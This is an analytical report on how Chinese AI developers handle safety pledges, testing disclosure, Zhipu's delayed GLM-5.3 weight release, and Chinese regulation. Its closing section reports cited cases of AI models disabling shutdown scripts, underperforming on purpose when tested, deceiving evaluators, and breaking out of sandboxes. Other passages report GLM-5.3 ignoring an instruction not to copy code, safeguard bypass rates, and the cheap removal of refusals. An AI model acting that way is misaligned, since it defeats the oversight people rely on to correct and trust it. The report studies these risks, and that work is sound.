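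The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the work, and CAICT drafted the text with the companies. The announcement does not mention AIIA. In July, CAICT had also helped present a narrower pledge on how agents handle personal information. That pledge was meant to fill a gap in the existing rules, and its first 31 signatories included Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). CAICT has been involved in all of these pledges, though the host organisation has changed.

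The companies that founded the November convention are mostly large and well established. They include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Ant and ByteDance's Chinese video business, Douyin, along with the phone makers Xiaomi, OPPO and Honor and several security firms. 东方财富网's *《智能体发展自律公约》乌镇发布，深演智能成为发起单位* (2026) adds Volcano Engine. These two reports name at least 18 of the 20 founders but not the start-ups Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or 01.AI, so at most two of these five could be founders. Other organisations are free to join.

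The convention has eight parts, most of them about making agents work together and spreading their use. Companies promise to build systems for identifying agents and connecting them across platforms, to protect users, and to bring agents into more industries. Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, said that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials.

The part on security is more specific about systems that act on their own than anything in the AIIA Commitments. According to *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, companies should assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour and install circuit breakers that cut in when something goes wrong. The listed dangers include agents that exceed their authority, leak private information or go out of control.

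A circuit breaker stops only a particular agent that is already running. The developer can fix the fault and restart the agent, and has not promised to withhold the model behind it. The Seoul commitments apply earlier, when a company is deciding whether to build or release a model.

The founders of the convention also agreed to build a shared system to exchange information about risks and respond to them together. CAICT had complained in January that information about weaknesses in AI systems was scattered among companies, which had no platform for sharing it. If the system works, one developer could warn the others about a dangerous fault before it causes harm elsewhere. The published accounts do not say whether foreign companies could take part or whether the state would receive the same warnings.

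Officials were closely involved in the launch. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, spoke at the forum where the convention appeared, and the organisers also launched a platform there for registering agents' identities, according to 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC had already proposed an international initiative on trust and connections between agents in July. The founders promised to take the lead in carrying out the convention and to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, but the announcement sets no deadlines or penalties.

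## Have the companies published the safety work they promised?

The companies mostly had not published the safety work they promised until the autumn of 2026. By mid-September, nine leading Chinese developers, seven of them original AIIA signatories, had published safety test results for fewer than one in 25 of their models. Several of them published considerably more within the next few weeks.

### Test results for 31 of 857 releases

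SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only nine of the 857, or 1.1 per cent, had a result at or before launch.

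SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that SemiAnalysis counted as results only specific published findings about a particular version of a model. These findings could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. By that definition, a description of a company's safety team or a general assurance that it had tested its models would not count.

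Results for another 16 models came out after launch. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model in those six weeks, and late results can only warn them.

Of the nine results available on launch day over more than five years, only four covered how safely the model behaves, and only three included tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. SecurityLab reports that the results for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those dangers.

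These percentages do not measure how well the companies kept their promises. The count begins in 2021, three years before any of them signed a commitment. It also averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many small variants and minor updates, which matter less than a flagship model. The figure for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, is a better guide to recent conduct because most Chinese reasoning models appeared after the companies signed the AIIA Commitments. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93 per cent of them, so the developers were publishing somewhat more than before, but still very little.

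Few of these failures to publish clearly break a promise, because the AIIA Commitments require companies to test before release but not to publish the results. Zhipu's and MiniMax's failures are harder to excuse because both companies also signed the Seoul Commitments.

### What the companies may be testing in private

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases, but China Economic Review notes that the companies could have tested those models privately. Companies certainly do some private testing. A company filing a chatbot with the CAC must submit a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, though much of that work concerns forbidden content. It is less clear whether companies also test privately for severe risks, such as whether a model can help build a biological weapon or copy itself.

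The available evidence concerns DeepSeek. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites at least one anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't tell outsiders. The writer thinks there is less than a one in five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind, and objects to the secrecy even if it does.

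That estimate is a personal guess about tests of the highest standard. DeepSeek could easily be running simpler ones. It has an obvious reason to want to know whether its models can break into computer systems, because it runs them on its own servers and its engineers use them. Outsiders still cannot learn from an anonymous claim which models DeepSeek tested, what it found or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

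Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk. But a developer can leave out the dangerous details and still publish which risks it tested for, who did the testing and how the model scored. It can also show the full results to an outside auditor in confidence. If a company does neither, others can only trust its claims, which gives a foreign developer little basis for deciding whether to slow its own work in return.

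### CAICT as organiser and tester

CAICT has collected more information about the signatories' safety work than it has made public. In July 2025, as part of CAICT's follow-up, companies disclosed how they were carrying out the AIIA Commitments. Such disclosures can show that a company has a safety team, a testing procedure and an emergency plan. But they are the companies' own descriptions, and they may not show whether a procedure stops dangerous models or approves every model.

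The institute's tests could provide a check on those descriptions. CAICT published the first results from its safety benchmark in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI. SuperCLUE, a group that ranks Chinese models, had already published a safety benchmark in September 2023. *Abandoned?* asks whether Chinese testers kept up their benchmarks after announcing them. This matters because a single round of results is of little use for judging a company that releases its next model a few months later.

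CAICT did continue its safety evaluations, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers the latest round. State testing has also expanded. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These are real problems for users, but they are far less severe than the risks in the Seoul Commitments.

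CAICT has named the models in some of its tests and anonymised them in others. If, for example, it reported that ten unnamed models gave harmful answers to between 5 and 40 per cent of its questions, outsiders would learn that the models differ a good deal and that at least one is quite unsafe. A breakdown by subject would also show where Chinese models are weakest, and a second round with the same models and questions would show whether they were improving.

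Because the results don't name the models, outsiders can't tell whether the worst one belongs to Alibaba, which has an enormous number of users, or to a little-known company. They also can't use the results to check whether a particular signatory kept its promise to red-team. Independent researchers can't repeat the test, even if the model is open-weight and they could download it. ChinAI mentions a Peking study in which random garbled characters could set off endless reasoning, but another laboratory can check a finding like that only if it knows which model to test.

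Anonymity may persuade companies to take part. A firm that wants a good score as a selling point has no reason to volunteer a model it expects to do badly. If CAICT hides the names, it may get to test weaker models and can privately press their developers to fix them. The tests would then make some models safer, but only CAICT and perhaps other officials would know which companies did badly. A foreign government would have to ask CAICT, a Chinese state institute, whether a Chinese company was complying.

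### Grades beside the American developers

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares Chinese and American developers. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven experts graded each company in six areas. The overall score is an average on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The table gives the overall grades, and the grades in four of the six areas, for the eight companies that are American or Chinese.

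| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
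| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. They did better on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba both beat Meta and xAI. The evidence on current harms includes public safety benchmarks that anyone can run on a published model. The Chinese companies therefore look worst where the evidence depends most on what a developer chooses to reveal.

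The Future of Life Institute found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and gave it some credit for its incident response and the safety research built into its products. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It has safety staff in both the Qwen team and the group's security department. The institute listed no progress for DeepSeek.

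The institute advised all three companies, in identical words, to publish a full safety framework, set up a channel for whistleblowers and do more than follow the government's guidance. It called complete deference to the state on the gravest risks "complete passivity". It also wrote that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Even these low grades therefore include some credit for things the companies do because Chinese law requires them, which would explain how Zhipu and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one.

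Zhipu and DeepSeek both scored lower than in December 2025, while Alibaba's grade stayed the same. A fall from D to D- means little if a grader's mood or a new question can cause it.

The institute added two headings, safety incidents and military use, to the current harms area, and each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence. OpenAI and xAI also fell over the same period, and only Meta rose.

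Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the panel that graded the companies share its worries. That may explain why no company scored above a C+, but it does not explain how the companies ranked. The panel also included Yi Zeng, the Chinese researcher who had called for common thresholds when Zhipu signed in Seoul.

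A larger problem is that the index partly measures companies' willingness to answer questions. Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. If DeepSeek does test its models in private, the panel could not give it credit. Nationality does not determine the ranking, since the three failing grades went to one American company, one Chinese company and Mistral of France, which came last.

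### A framework from a state-backed laboratory

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk management framework for frontier models, the kind of document that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised but have not published. The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each severe risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should halt development or deployment.

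The laboratory also used the approach to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, the researchers' concerns and findings were similar to those of Western laboratories. Chinese developers could therefore borrow a framework and a set of tests from an institution in their own country.

The laboratory is in a very different position from the companies, however. Its main aim, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, is to support China's AI industry. The LessWrong writer who doubted DeepSeek's private testing praised the framework as detailed, but did not count the laboratory as a frontier developer. The laboratory gives up little by accepting a red line because it is unlikely to build a model that comes close to crossing it, whereas Zhipu might have to give up a model its investors were counting on.

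The framework weakens one possible excuse for the companies, which is that officials object to the idea of red lines for frontier models. If officials did object, a state-backed laboratory would probably not have published some. They might still be less comfortable with a company promising red lines to foreigners, but no Chinese developer has publicly given that as its reason for not publishing a framework.

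### The autumn of 2026

Tencent announced its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. Tencent (2026) said it would release the model's weights and system cards in the following days. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the card ran to 81 pages and included independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations.

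*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reported that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for attacks. This makes particular sense for an open-weight model. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, but teaching it a skill it never learned takes more, because someone would have to collect the missing material. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so Hy4 may be less useful for defense too.

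Other companies took different steps around the same time. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

Outsiders would need more detail to judge each of these measures. Moonshot's reduction could be large or trivial, and scores on a public hacking test from before and after the change would show which. The value of DeepSeek's assessment depends on who did it, how much access they had and whether they finished before the weights came out. DeepSeek also chose the assessor, as most developers do. China does have people who can do this work. Thorbecke mentions that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and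 found early, measurable signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed is the hardest to interpret. The company can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong, but it can also charge for one more easily. It would therefore have had a good commercial reason to keep the model closed even if the model had been harmless.

Thorbecke's column compares the recent measures with SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6 per cent, which it treats as the share of models that came with a safety report. But that figure includes results published long after launch. Only 1.1 per cent of models had results at launch, and this is the right comparison for Tencent's card, which came out within days of the model. The card is therefore a bigger departure from past practice than the column suggests.

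The companies seem to have taken these steps for reasons other than their written promises. Thorbecke points to the debate abroad about extreme risks and to growing pressure at home. None of these four companies signed the Seoul Commitments, and the AIIA Commitments do not require third-party evaluations, weaker cyber skills or closed weights. MiniMax and 01.AI signed both sets of commitments, but Thorbecke does not mention them.

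Tencent's card does not bind the company for its next model either. Tencent could publish a ten-page card for Hy5 that includes no outside evaluations without breaking any public promise.

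## What did Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3 show?

In August 2026, Zhipu showed that a Chinese developer could hold back an open-weight model and publicly give safety as the reason. It launched GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights for about two weeks because the model had become good at hacking sooner than the company expected. The delay is much weaker evidence that Zhipu follows the procedure it agreed to in Seoul. Zhipu has not said what test result would have made it wait longer, and after the release Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to get around.

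### The launch on 14 August

Zhipu had published the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. Soon afterwards, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, a smaller gap than AISI had measured for earlier open models. Zhipu therefore had good reason to expect questions about misuse of its next model.

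GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Zhipu wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

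Zhipu may have been more surprised by what the model could do with a software flaw after finding it. The scores Zhipu reported show a modest improvement at finding flaws and a very large one at building exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. The table compares these scores with those of Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

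| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploit tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Exploit tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Zhipu said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated at managing the risks of open models. He spoke on the day of the announcement, before outsiders could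 test the strengthened safeguards.

The delay applied only to the weights. On 19 August Zhipu opened the model's API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model on Zhipu's servers. It charged the same price as for GLM-5.2 and promised the weights for 28 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026). For about nine days, people could pay to use GLM-5.3 but could not download it. Opening the API first was sensible because Zhipu kept control of the model in the meantime.

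Zhipu released the weights on or about 28 August. By 6 September, the model's page on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in the past month. Automated systems and repeat visitors probably account for many of these.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Zhipu described three layers of protection. A filter outside the model catches abusive requests, a second check assesses the purpose of a task while the model works on it, and the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Zhipu also reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

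Zhipu said at the launch that the model's own training was the only safeguard that would still work once the weights were open, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. Zhipu also acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

Two of the three layers therefore stopped protecting against anyone who downloaded the model. Zhipu could use the two weeks to improve the model's refusals, but better filters on its own servers would do nothing about copies elsewhere. The trusted access programme had the same weakness, because someone Zhipu had declined to verify could download the weights and try to remove the refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the case, puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

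A delay can also help by letting security firms use a model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get access to it. Anthropic made this argument in April when it restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Zhipu likewise gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

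Two weeks is a short head start, however, because a program's maintainers have to confirm a flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Zhipu's partners had started earlier. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that more than ten security teams had worked with Zhipu since GLM-5.2 and had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Zhipu announced that total on launch day, so the delay did not lead to those discoveries.

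吕 makes clear that the teams were red-teaming real code, which means they were using GLM-5.3 to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Their work shows how useful the model is to defenders, but not how readily it would help an attacker. Some accounts make the work sound like a safety test of the model itself. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), for example, describes "intensive red-teaming trials" of GLM-5.3 with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms.

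The partners may also have tested the safeguards during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Zhipu's description of the model gives detailed settings for its capability tests but no results from such an evaluation.

Zhipu also had a commercial reason to draw attention to the model's hacking ability. By mid-September, 100 security organisations had built GLM models into their products and work, and cybersecurity had become the first specialised field to bring the company substantial revenue. Announcing that a model is too capable to release immediately is good advertising to such customers. KrASIA reports that Zhipu's shares fell 3.6 per cent on launch day, though it is impossible to tell whether the delay contributed.

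### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. In July, CAISI had found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of an American model released four months before it. By CAISI's measure, Zhipu's gap with the American leaders had stayed about the same.

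*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of how an open-source program runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

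Anthropic's figure of 12 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is lower than the 54.4 per cent Zhipu reported because the two companies scored the test differently. Zhipu gave credit for partial progress and combined the model's results from several runs, whereas Anthropic counted only finished exploits. Their comparisons with Mythos also differ because Zhipu used the newer Mythos 5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3. Together, the results suggest that Zhipu reached in August roughly the level Anthropic had reached in April, which matches CAISI's estimate.

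Anthropic also tried the model on a more realistic task. Vonk reports that a researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a private copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and used them together to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. An attacker with the same tools would have needed very little time and perhaps not much skill.

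The most damaging finding for Zhipu was that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", although they accepted that defenders could benefit from the model too.

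Anthropic is a direct competitor of Zhipu. It sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. It also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers, where filters can support the model's own refusals. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 runs it without Zhipu's filters. A comparison with other open-weight models would be fairer to Zhipu. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

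However, other testers have since supported the main findings. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It refused none of the offensive tasks. In separate tests, it repeatedly copied code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. The next day, 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

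Zhipu does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic. The next day, 证券时报 reported Anthropic's criticism alongside the safeguards Zhipu had described in August, but included no new statement from the company. Zhipu also did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report. In a reply, Zhipu could have explained whether it knew, when it released the weights, how easily its safeguards failed, and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

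The release may have done little harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. But that was less than six weeks after the release, and attackers who run a copy on their own computers leave Zhipu no record, so investigators might never learn which model they used. There is also evidence of benefits, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails had stopped American models from helping.

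### Whether the delay followed the Seoul procedure

The Seoul procedure calls for a company to set a threshold in advance, compare a test result with it, add safeguards where needed and base its decision on the comparison. The public record covers only parts of this process.

Zhipu has not published a safety framework, so it has no published threshold. Its remark that cyber capability grew "faster than we expected" shows that it had some kind of forecast, but not that it had set a limit on what it would accept. It may have had an internal limit that GLM-5.3 crossed, but if so, outsiders cannot tell what the limit was or whether Zhipu chose it before seeing the results.

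Zhipu published test results detailed enough to show a serious increase in GLM-5.3's ability to attack software. But it compared them with the scores of GLM-5.2 and rival models. That comparison helps customers choose a model, but it cannot show whether a model is safe to release, because the models could all be too dangerous or all be safe enough.

The available documentation describes only the design of the safeguards. Zhipu has not shown what it changed between 14 and 28 August or how much difference the changes made. It could have published the share of harmful requests that the model refused at the start and end of the delay. Anthropic's tests give an idea of how the safeguards performed after release, but there are no earlier results to compare them with.

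Zhipu's decision to delay the GLM-5.3 weights is better documented than its decision to release them. In its launch post, quoted by SemiAnalysis, Zhipu said the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks", so it gave a date before finishing the assessments that were supposed to come first. It may have been confident of the results and ready to postpone again if they were bad. Zhipu released the weights on schedule, without publicly explaining what the assessments had found. The delay looks more like a fixed waiting period than a hold until the model passed a test.

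Zhipu has not published a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise to withhold such a model. The delay did go beyond the AIIA Commitments, which include no pledge to delay a release.

### What state bodies knew

No published account of the delay mentions an order or approval from a state body. Zhipu presented the decision as its own and attributed it to its own findings about the model.

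The only documented contact with the state concerns software flaws that Zhipu and its partners discovered. By launch day, they had begun submitting the flaws to CNNVD and CNVD, two national vulnerability databases, so that the affected software's developers could fix them. The databases' operators could have learned from the submissions that GLM models were finding serious flaws in widely used software. But there is no evidence that Zhipu discussed the model's release with them or sought their permission for it.

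Zhipu may have consulted officials in private. If GLM-5.3 exceeded an internal threshold and Zhipu followed the notification policy it reported in 2025, a regulator knew about the problem before or during the delay. Neither Zhipu nor any regulator has said that this happened.

Zhipu announced the delay two weeks before it released the weights, so officials could learn of it without a private warning. If any state body objected during that time, the objection did not prevent the release.

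## What does Chinese law require of AI developers?

To file a public chatbot with the CAC, a Chinese developer mainly has to show that the chatbot does not produce forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. The main binding rules do not require developers to check whether a model can escape human control or help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, though official guidance now describes some of these dangers in detail.

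### From development to launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023. The law firm White & Case describes them as China's first administrative regulation specific to such services. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A company's duties therefore begin when it prepares to launch, whereas the Seoul Commitments also cover training.

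A start-up that wants to put a new chatbot online first assesses the chatbot's safety with a bank of test questions, then applies through the CAC's office in its province. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), regulators must get access to the model before launch so that they can check its performance themselves, and both the provincial office and the national CAC have to approve it. Although the process is called "filing", Concordia AI compares it to a licensing regime.

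A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a shorter process, called registration, with the local CAC office. In both cases the app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 apps and functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing. The CAC approved 133 in September and October 2026, or more than two a day. The notice lists approvals but not refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many chatbots fail or how hard the test is to pass.

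Providers' duties continue after launch. Under the measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

The police also inspect models and services that have already been filed or registered. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau had local police carry out these checks, as 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reported on 6 December. The bureau found that most operators still focused their protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" (让模型少说错话). They had little verifiable control over how people used the output or where data went.

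The bureau also warned that filing is "an entry procedure, not proof of safety" (准入程序，不是安全证明). A company that builds on a filed model must still do its own safety assessment. The bureau gave no figures and named no companies, so its findings cannot be tied to DeepSeek or Alibaba in particular. They are still an unusually frank official account of what companies do to satisfy the current system.

Chatbots that act as emotional companions face additional rules. According to an analysis from the University of Cologne, providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, when they make major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. None of these triggers depends on whether the model has acquired a dangerous ability.

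### The 31 risks in the national standard

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), explains what the pre-launch assessment should cover. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies are not automatically obliged to follow. However, its introduction says that it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade the CAC in some other way.

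The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It also recommends that developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
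| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Political content comes first on the list, and its group has one of the two highest minimum numbers of questions per risk. But the group also includes terrorism, violence and false information, which developers in many other countries also test for. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a developer can decide how to distribute the other 870 or more.

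A model passes only if at least 90 per cent of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. The developer should also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass simply by refusing to talk about China.

Other parts of the standard resemble ordinary software security. Developers should check the model for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, separate the training and operating environments, and reassess the model after important updates. They also should not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

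The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. Concordia AI notes that the earlier document mentioned "long-term risks", such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. Neither the standard's main requirements nor its list of 31 risks includes these. The drafters may have thought these risks too uncertain to test for, or planned to deal with them elsewhere.

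Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questioned whether regulators could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing fiercely and replacing their models quickly. The police bureau's findings about six months later suggest this doubt was reasonable, at least for data controls.

### The companies that helped write the test

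Ten of the 17 original AIIA signatories contributed to the standard, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. The standard's list of drafting organisations confirms this, and includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not Zhipu, Tencent or ByteDance.

The China Media Project concludes that the standard probably shows what China mainly means by "AI safety and security" in the AIIA Commitments, with political security first. It offers this as a correction to Singer, who saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards. The overlap in membership shows that the signatories knew the state's definition of *anquan* well. But any company would want a say in a test that its products have to pass, so the signatories may accept other definitions too.

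The group also asked three models, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. GLM-4.5 and R1 recommended none and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. In answer to another question, GLM-4.5 denied that Taiwan had undergone a "democratization process".

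The China Media Project reports only a couple of test questions, asked in English before the standard took effect, with no foreign model for comparison. It reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so the answer may differ from what users of DeepSeek's own app would see. But an outside provider would probably not run DeepSeek's filters, which suggests that the official line came from the model's training. The examples show that an open-weight model can keep its political controls when run outside its developer's service, but they don't show how common such controls are or how well the same companies test for other dangers.

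### Framework 3.0 and loss of control

Officials consider a much wider range of AI risks than the filing test covers. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released a new edition of its general guidance, prepared under the CAC's direction, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier editions came out in 2024 and 2025.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that models may break rules to finish a task, obtain access or resources without permission, deceive their evaluators and hide their capabilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately did worse when they detected they were being tested. In other cases, models trying to improve a test score broke out of their isolated environment and into real outside systems.

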